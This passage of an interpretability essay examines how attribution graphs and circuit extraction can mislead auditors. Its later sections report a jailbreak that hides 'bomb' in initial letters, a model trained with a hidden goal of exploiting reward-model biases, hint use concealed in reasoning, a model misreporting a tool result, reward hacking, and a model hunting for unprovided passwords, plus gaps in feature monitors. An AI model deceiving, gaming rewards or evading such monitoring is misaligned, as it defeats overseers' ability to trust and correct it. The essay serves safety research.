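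The result for connections also depends on which models are compared. When half the weights were zero, the overlap with the dense model was 0.326, compared with 0.186 for random choices. A high overlap can be misleading if there are few groups to choose from. Two extractions from the same 75%-sparse model had an overlap of about 0.8, but the overlap for random choices was already 0.75–0.77.

### What stayed the same

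Merging the query and key nodes barely changed the size of the graphs. Sheng and Fu compared models whose reinforcement learning started from three kinds of earlier training: single-rule tasks alone, combined tasks alone, or a curriculum that began with single-rule tasks and added the others. The average share of nodes in a graph differed by at most 0.024 between the merged and separate versions, and the three groups kept the same ranking by graph size. The core circuit has no query or key nodes, so they extracted it twice instead and again got the same ranking.

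The ranking did change with the type of graph and the pruning threshold, however:

| Graph | Ranking from largest to smallest |
|---|---|
| Core circuit | Single-rule, combined, curriculum |
| Fixed-loss graph, loss limit of 0.04 | Curriculum, single-rule, combined |
| Fixed-loss graph, loss limits of 0.08 to 0.20 | Single-rule, curriculum, combined |

An auditor who used the core circuit would conclude that the curriculum produces the smallest circuits, but one who used the fixed-loss graph at its strictest limit would conclude that it produces the largest. The strictest limit is the least reliable of these settings, because only 30% of the extractions met it. Sheng and Fu also warn against comparing sizes across types of graph, since each type has its own set of possible nodes.

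Another test involved "bridge" nodes, which appear in the core circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for the single rules it uses. These nodes might combine the rules. In the 75%-sparse model after reinforcement learning, ablating all of them lowered accuracy on every combined task, from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%. Accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher.

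This supports the interpretation for that model, but that model was the only one of four in which performance dropped on all five combined tasks. In the dense model, ablating about 54,000 bridge nodes on "(p and q) or r" left accuracy unchanged at 53.5%. Either those nodes do little for the task or other parts of the model took over their role. An auditor who saw only the graphs could easily give the bridge nodes the same label in both models.

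These graphs are also far too large to read. At the main loss limit, the fixed-loss graphs averaged about 42,000 nodes. The study is therefore evidence about conclusions researchers draw from graph statistics, and the effect on someone reading a small diagram could be larger or smaller.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Circuits that look different can still do the same thing. In the copying task from Makou and colleagues, the rule is always the same, but the words vary in how often they occur in the training data. The researchers sorted the words into four frequency bands and added a control condition that drew from all four. They then ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, three times per condition on each of five models, producing 75 circuits. The models came from the open Pythia family and had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

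At first, the circuits seemed to show that models handle rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for words in different bands. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands got 92% of the more common words right, while circuits for the more common bands got only 72% of the rarer words right. An auditor could reasonably conclude from these results that rare words need additional circuitry.

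To test whether the edges ACDC had selected for only one band were specialised for that band, the researchers added them to the edges shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, so they helped with copying in general. The same number of random edges added only one point. About 90% of the edges unique to one condition also appeared in only one of its three runs, so they were mostly due to chance in the search. In the four larger models, keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only the edges shared by all five.

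The method can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. Circuits had an overlap of 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. On another language task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits again looked different but worked across bands, although those for rarer words were no longer consistently larger.

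Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state between prompts from different bands, and the answer changed to match the new state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. That figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, near the end of the network. The answer is nearly complete by then, so the swap would probably work even if the earlier steps had been different. The circuits also combine all token positions and don't separate features within a part, so they could miss specialisation at either level.

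The one real difference between common and rare words was that the models settled on their answer later for rare words, after 78–90% of the layers compared with 61–72% for common ones. The circuits' different edges don't explain this delay.

The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* slightly overstates the paper's evidence. The circuits produce largely interchangeable results, but the model might still contain several independent routes to the same answer. The researchers say their findings are consistent with this but don't establish it.

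### What a single graph can establish

Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when other explanations fit the available evidence equally well. For circuits, this means that different graphs can pass the same tests. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that listed every possible explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. That work found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of each circuit, and more of both as the networks grew.

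An auditor can't treat every edge in a circuit as necessary, or every missing edge as unused. Comparing circuits is also risky. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, which means that two circuits of the same size would share about 56% of their edges. Suppose an auditor extracts one circuit before a model is retrained and another afterwards, and finds that 44% of the edges have changed. The retraining might have had no effect, because two extractions from an unchanged model differ by that much.

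Repeating the extraction provides a baseline for such comparisons. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting each circuit at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of the extractions. This is practical for small models, since their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten GPU-hours each. They also recommend testing each circuit under the other's conditions before calling two mechanisms different. Differences between circuits are sometimes real, as in the pronoun experiment described earlier, where circuits that had passed the same test gave different answers on new prompts.

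Nobody knows how far this applies to attribution graphs, and Makou and colleagues leave open the question of circuits made of features. Repetition is less useful here because pruning the same raw graph by the same rule always gives the same result. To get a different graph, the auditor would have to change the transcoder or the threshold. In the software-licence example, the cross-layer graph suggested memorised text, while the per-layer graph suggested general grammar.

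### Guaranteeing a stable circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address one cause of this instability, the choice of example prompts or images. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make many smaller versions of the dataset by deleting each example at random, with a probability of 60% in their default for images.
2. Run the search on every version. They use 1,000.
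3. Keep a part of the model if it almost always appears in the circuit, and exclude it if it almost never does. The default cut-off is 95% in both cases.
4. Mark every other part as undecided and leave it out of the final circuit.

Suppose someone replaces one example in the original dataset. In 60% of the random versions that example is missing anyway, so the replacement changes nothing. Even if it reversed the decision in all the other 40%, a part that had appeared 95% of the time would still appear at least 55% of the time, which is a majority. The number of changes r that the guarantee covers is

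r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

where τ is the cut-off, p is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the result before rounding is 1.17, so the default guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. To cover five changes at the same cut-off, the method would have to delete about 89% of the examples each time, leaving about 11 out of every 100. Large datasets can tolerate this, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes. Because the method estimates the percentages from a sample of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

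On GPT-2, the certified circuits needed 58% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits for the John and Mary task and 75% fewer for the war-years task, and both kinds of circuit had perfect accuracy. For an image model on standard photographs, certification raised the average accuracy of circuits for individual classes from 83% to 95% and cut their number of parts by about half.

The largest gain needs more caution. Accuracy on a set of especially difficult photographs rose from 60% to 94%, a relative gain of 56%, but the full model classified only 7% of them correctly. A circuit that gets most of them right is therefore a poor description of what the model does on those photographs. The test also uses only images from the circuit's own class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles.

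Checking that a result stays stable when the data changes also can't correct a mistake that the search makes every time. In the earlier OR-gate example, EAP gave both routes a score of zero because either one was enough. It would do the same on every version of the dataset, so the method would certify that neither route belongs in the circuit. Breaking ties by head number, as in the Lean experiment, could give a perfectly stable result that has no connection to how the model works.

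Backup routes can also disappear when a search picks route A in half of its runs and route B in the other half. Neither reaches 95%, so the certified circuit contains neither. Requiring strict agreement can also remove most of a circuit's accuracy. In the largest model in the Pythia experiments, the edges shared by all five conditions kept only 14% of it, while the edges shared by most conditions kept nearly all of it. The certified circuits Anani and colleagues tested had no such loss, but an auditor would still be safer with a diagram that showed the undecided parts.

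Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of a model's behaviour. The guarantee applies to one search method, one dataset and a limited number of changes to that dataset. It doesn't cover a different type of node or a different kind of ablation, two of the choices that changed the conclusions in other studies.

### A plausible label for the wrong step

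Even a stable and accurate graph can mislead a reader through its labels. Anthropic's researchers first thought one addition feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. The text examples fitted the first label because such sums always end in 5. A feature for all sums ending in 5 should also be active on 32 + 53, and this one was not. It was an entry in a lookup table that a later feature uses to work out the sum.

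The two labels lead to different predictions. An auditor using the wrong one would expect suppressing the feature to disrupt 32 + 53 as well as 36 + 59. They would also think the model had already worked out the last digit, when it was still one step away.

The model needs this extra step because a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't detect every sum ending in 5 without also responding to some that don't. Suppose such a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is above zero. If it is active on both 6 + 9 and 2 + 3, the two totals together are positive. Swapping the second numbers gives 6 + 3 and 2 + 9, which use the same four contributions, so the feature must also be active on at least one of these, even though neither 9 nor 11 ends in 5.

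The researchers made other mistakes on addition. They had trouble telling apart features that represent rough sizes at different scales. They also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the data.

### Evidence from human readers

These mistakes show that experts can misread a feature, but not how often auditors would reach wrong conclusions about a model, or whether simpler graphs would make such errors more likely. A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no controlled study in which people judged a model from circuit graphs simplified to different degrees.

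The closest study in that search, *CafGa* (2025), covers a different kind of explanation. It presents a tool for customising explanations that show how much each part of the input text contributed to a model's answer. In the first stage of its user study, people with no experience of such explanations made their own. In the second, participants saw sets of three, one made by a person and two by automatic methods, and chose the one that best informed them about the model's reasoning and whether it was correct. Their choices show which explanation they found helpful, but people can prefer an explanation that leads them to the wrong conclusion.

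Research on circuit graphs has mostly used automatic measures instead of human readers. Patel and colleagues used such measures to find that groups made automatically are as interpretable as groups made by people. *ADAG* describes all earlier circuit tracing as relying on people's ad hoc interpretation of each feature. If that is right, two auditors could disagree about the same graph, so a study would need several readers per graph to separate their disagreements from the effects of simplification.

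Such a study could extend the prediction test that Barez and colleagues propose by giving one group a lightly pruned graph, another a heavily pruned one and a third a finished diagram. It could also record people's confidence, to test whether a tidier diagram raises it without improving their accuracy.

With automation, people may soon never see most graphs. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for human review. If an auditor used the same process, a misleading label could keep a graph from being flagged, and no human reviewer could catch the mistake.

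## Whether a readable graph can hide a mechanism that matters for alignment

Most of the examples so far involve names, sums and grammar, where a missing step does little harm. An auditor is more likely to ask why a model refused a request, made up a fact or followed a goal that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's researchers have published graphs for all of these behaviours. A graph can leave out an important cause even when the rest of it makes sense.

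### A refusal that leads back to error nodes

In one test, a user asked for an Office macro that finds and steals passwords, but scrambled the letters of the key words and mixed up the capitals. The model refused. Ameisen and colleagues found refusal features active where the model's reply begins, but couldn't trace them back to the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

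The graph fits two explanations equally well: the model understood the request, or it only reacted to the strange spelling. An auditor would want to know which is true. A model that understood the request would probably refuse it in other disguises too, but one that only reacted to the spelling might refuse a harmless request typed badly and accept a harmful one with a neater disguise.

The researchers aren't surprised by the error nodes, since a CLT is likely to do badly on text so unlike its usual input. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that matter most. Lindsey and colleagues report that, more generally, error nodes are often so common that they hide the important circuits.

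At least this gap is visible in the full graph. Whether it stays visible in the finished diagram depends on which nodes someone chooses to draw.

### False answers and features that stay off

A standard graph doesn't show inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features that known names suppress in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's companion study found that the format of a conversation between a human and an assistant is enough to activate these features, and that unfamiliar names activate them further. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

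A graph of that second answer can show the Jordan features that promote basketball, but not the features whose inactivity let the model answer at all.

To find them, the researchers compared the two prompts and looked at features active on at least one. These included the "can't answer" features, which were on for Batkin and weak or off for Jordan. They then built a graph for the Jordan prompt that explained these features instead of the output, and it showed the suppression. As a test, they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

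The same mechanism helps explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. An auditor who saw only the features promoting the title would probably conclude that the model had learned the wrong author, and would miss that the mechanism for preventing guesses had failed.

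The researchers think, however, that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model refuse, and most of the experiments needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity.

The researchers had the same problem with inactive features when they studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked the model to put them together and explain how to make one. The model spelled out the word and started to comply before it stopped. Graphs for the next few words showed only copying and simple grammar, and didn't show why the model hadn't refused yet.

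The researchers compared these graphs with one for an undisguised request and guessed that the model had represented the bomb but hadn't yet connected it with the request to make one. Activating a "make a bomb" feature on the word "BOMB", at ten times its later strength, could make the model refuse immediately. This supports their guess, but they needed the undisguised request to think of it.

### A model with a hidden goal

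The companion study also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on fictional documents about a study of these biases. They then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train it to act on some of the biases, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

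To build the graphs, Anthropic's team trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. The CLT's training text included the fictional documents but none of the conversations used to teach the behaviour. One of its features represented the biases as the documents described them. The team tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format, a request for a poem about Paris, which relates to one of the biases.

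The team found five more features that seemed related, then made graphs for three kinds of biased answer. In each graph, the reward-model features contributed to the answer. The table shows what happened when the team suppressed these features.

| Biased behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem the user asked for | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
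| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Suggesting chocolate as a soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

This is good evidence that the features influence the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could have discovered the goal from a graph. The team knew the goal in advance and chose prompts that brought out known biases. They could recognise the main feature because they knew about the fictional study. The CLT's training data also included the documents, and a dictionary trained on other text might not have contained the feature.

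An auditor would find it odd that a feature about an obscure study of reward models is active in every conversation, but would first have to notice that feature among all the others that are active whenever the assistant responds.

### How simplification could remove the goal

The published graphs kept the reward-model features, but someone who didn't know about the goal could have lost them at several stages.

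A weak path can still decide the model's answer. In the chocolate example, the path through the reward-model features was weak. Features that respond to recipes in general promoted "chocolate" more strongly, apparently because training had also taught the model a direct habit of recommending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recipe features add 5.0 to the score for "chocolate", the reward-model features add 0.5, and "vegetables" scores 5.2. The reward-model features supply only 9% of the score for "chocolate", but without them the model would answer "vegetables".

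The researchers observed the weak path and the changed answer, but the claim that pruning would remove such a path is an inference. Whether it would depends on the threshold and on how many features share the 9%. In the small invented graph, pruning removed the suppressing feature, which had a larger share than this.

Ameisen and colleagues suggested setting aside "boring" features that are active on every prompt in a family of similar prompts. If those prompts were ordinary conversations, this would also remove the main reward-model feature. This removal is inferred from the feature's observed constant activity.

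**Action through attention.** Researchers observed this loss in the bomb jailbreak. The model's refusal began with "However" at the start of a new sentence, and the graph showed "new sentence" features promoting that word. When the researchers set these features to zero and held attention patterns fixed, the model still mostly refused, but without "However". When they let the attention patterns respond, the model continued to comply. The features therefore helped determine whether the model refused, but an auditor reading the graph would think they affected only how it worded the refusal.

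Anthropic's team made graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features fell loosely into several groups, so refusal probably doesn't depend on a single mechanism. If two of the groups can do the same job, a search for the smallest circuit could drop one of them, as with the OR gate.

Attention does contain parallel routes. On a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found that the model attends to "Sue" for two separate reasons: it follows "Mary", and it is an aunt's name. They call even this description a "dramatic oversimplification". They observed this redundancy directly, but the claim that a diagram could hide a backup route for harmful behaviour is an inference. An auditor also cannot assume that a refusal mechanism works on its own. When researchers zeroed everything outside the refusal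 circuit in Qwen, the circuit leaned towards compliance.

The main reward-model feature was easy to name because it responded to text about the fictional study. The other five were harder to interpret from their text examples. Since the reward-model features get most of their input from features for conversations with an assistant, someone who didn't know the background could reasonably group the five under the label "assistant dialogue". An automatic annotator told to ignore formatting, like the one from Patel and colleagues, might leave them out. This is also an inference.

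### A model trained to use hints without saying so

In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar studied a simpler kind of hidden behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The model wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hint. It got 98% of the questions right with a hint and 38% without one.

They then ran the CLTs from Gemma Scope 2, which Google had trained on the original model, on the retrained model. If the CLTs reconstruct the retrained model's activity less accurately than the original's, retraining has probably added computation that their features don't cover. In an attribution graph based on the same CLTs, that computation would appear in the error nodes, where an auditor could see its size but not what it did.

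The method did detect a change. Most of the new computation was in layers 20 to 23, and two features that were never active in the original model were now active on every prompt tested. Singhal and Kumar describe these as candidate parts of the mechanism that hides the hint.

They also compared prompts with correct hints and prompts with wrong ones. The changes in reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.971, which they take as proof that the mechanism conceals hints whatever their content. That conclusion seems too strong, because the correlation could be this high even if the parts of the changes specific to hints were unrelated. They found that the hint-specific part was about ten times smaller than the total change caused by training. If the two sets of prompts shared a change with ten times the standard deviation of the unrelated hint-specific parts, the correlation would still be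 10² / (10² + 1²), or about 0.99.

Singhal and Kumar acknowledge that the CLTs couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in answer format. An auditor with these tools would learn that training had changed the model, and roughly where, but not that the model had learned to use hints secretly.

### Attribution graphs in alignment assessments

Laboratories have begun to use attribution graphs to study behaviour they hadn't planted in the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's pre-release tests, contains two examples.

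One investigation began with an automated audit, which found that the model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In a typical example, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. In an initial analysis, the researchers found features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user.

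The graph shows two competing routes to the answer. One attends to the tool's output and promotes 492. The other attends to an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this second route determined the model's answer. Anthropic describes this as a more benign explanation than intentional deception.

The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from, but weaker evidence about intent. A model that deliberately replaced the tool's answer with its own would also have to get that answer from somewhere, so the same two routes could appear in either case. To tell an innocent mistake from a deliberate one, an auditor would need to know why the second route prevailed over the first, and the published diagram doesn't show that.

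Other methods, however, found signs of deception. Features for deception and mistakes became active on the tokens after 491. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, described the reply as deceptive at that point. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced doubtful replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model inserted the number for the benign reason and then recognised that its report was misleading, and the timing supports this. But a graph of how the model chose 491 can't include anything that happened afterwards, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have missed the later signs of deception.

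The other example is a geometry problem from training. The model repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but kept writing 48, which training had mistakenly rewarded. In the graph, the answer traces back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question. An activation oracle applied to the question also described 48 as the standard answer. The graph supports the claim that a memorised answer was present, which fits what the researchers knew about the faulty reward.

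Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed its recurring methods for studying the model's internals. Attribution graphs weren't among them, though Anthropic may still have made one for a particular case. Much of the work instead relied on monitoring individual features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking across large numbers of training transcripts. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active as the model searched for files that would reveal how its task was scored.

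This kind of monitoring can cover far more text than hand-drawn graphs, but it may miss a mechanism that is always active. The pipeline flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. If that set contained similar conversations, a feature equally active in all of them would rarely trigger a flag.

### Remedies and their limits

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can build the graph backwards from that feature instead of from the output, as Anthropic's team did with the "can't answer" features. Nodes are then ranked by their influence on that feature, so the feature's causes remain visible even if it has little effect on the next word.

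This works only if the auditor already suspects a mechanism and the dictionary contains the right feature. Even then it can fail. For the malware request, the researchers knew which refusal features they wanted to explain, but couldn't explain them because of the error nodes.

Knowing what activates a feature also isn't enough to know what it does. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes searched for passwords and access keys it hadn't been given. When Anthropic's researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model became less likely to do this, often because it stopped and refused. They found that such features can encourage a forbidden action in some contexts and discourage it in others. An auditor who traced such a feature and assumed it caused the bad behaviour could easily get the direction of its effect wrong.

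Contrasting prompts can reveal both inactive features and constant ones, but only if the auditor chooses the right contrast. Comparing two ordinary conversations would cancel out the main reward-model feature, because it is active in both. Comparing the same text with and without the conversation format exposes it. But the auditor has to think of this comparison first, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a hypothesis gives up some of the method's main advantage, that researchers can explore without one.

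Auditors would have to guess less about what is missing if each diagram came with a record of what was cut. The record could give the share of influence lost to error nodes, to pruning and to the choice of boxes, list the most influential features left out, and state whether anyone traced attention. Software could then search the omitted features for labels that deserve a closer look.

Such a report is more useful if features are cut after the transcoder is trained. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that the best way to get a graph of a given size was to train a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted, then prune the graph. They were trying to improve the replacement score, but the approach also helps auditors, who can list and restore pruned features but have no labels for activity the transcoder never captured.

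No list of omissions can be complete. The unpruned graph may contain thousands of features, and tens of millions more are inactive. The report can state how large the error nodes are but not what they represent.

The computation required limits all of these remedies, because a graph normally explains one token and a reasoning model may write thousands. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, a 2026 paper, notes that full circuit tracing takes a lot of computation on long, multi-step reasoning. An auditor therefore has to choose a few tokens to examine, and a mechanism that acts elsewhere in the response will not appear in any of the graphs.

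### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Researchers often defend incomplete graphs by saying that they only generate hypotheses, which is how Lindsey and colleagues treat them. On this view, an omission is tolerable because nobody takes the graph as conclusive.

That is a good defence when the aim is discovery. The graphs for the hidden-goal model suggested that certain features promoted biased answers, and suppressing those features confirmed it. That finding holds even if the graphs left out other parts of the mechanism. If the graphs had suggested a false hypothesis, a well-designed experiment would have had a good chance of exposing it.

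The defence doesn't work for a claim that a mechanism is absent. If a mechanism is missing from the graph, auditors have no hypothesis about it to test, so they don't run the experiment that would reveal it.

Two examples from the companion study show the difference. In both, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. In one, the user suggested a final answer, and the graph showed the model working backwards from that suggestion to find a number that would lead to it. The researchers tested this by changing the suggestion, and the model's reasoning changed to reach the new answer.

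In the other, the model was given no suggested answer and claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model seemed to be guessing. But the researchers say they can't rule out computation that their method doesn't show, such as a bias towards digits that are common in cosines. No single experiment would settle the question the way changing the suggestion did.

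How much a clean graph should reassure an auditor depends on how often the method would reveal a mechanism that was really there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, that graphs would reveal such a goal 25% of the time, and that they never give a false alarm. If an auditor finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

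If graphs would reveal it 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but the companion study similarly warns of a "very significant likelihood" that its own methods miss important safety-relevant computation, and says that finding no problems would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

Making more graphs helps less than it would if their failures were independent. If each graph had an independent 25% chance of revealing the goal, 20 graphs would miss it only 0.3% of the time. But if the dictionary has no feature for the goal, or the goal acts through attention that the method doesn't trace, all 20 graphs can miss it for the same reason.

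Laboratories don't have to rely on graphs alone. In the case of the misreported tool result, feature activity and the activation oracle revealed signs of deception that the graph couldn't show. Combining methods helps most when they have different weaknesses. Two methods that depend on similar dictionaries of features could both miss a concept that neither dictionary contains.

To support a claim that a model has no hidden goal, researchers would need to measure how often auditors find goals that are there. They could hide known goals in some models and not in others, give the graphs to auditors who don't know which is which, and count how many goals the auditors find. The companion study did not test its hidden-goal model this way, since its researchers already knew the goal. Anthropic later replicated that model and found a relevant feature, but did not run an auditing game. Its researchers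 are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team uncover the goal.
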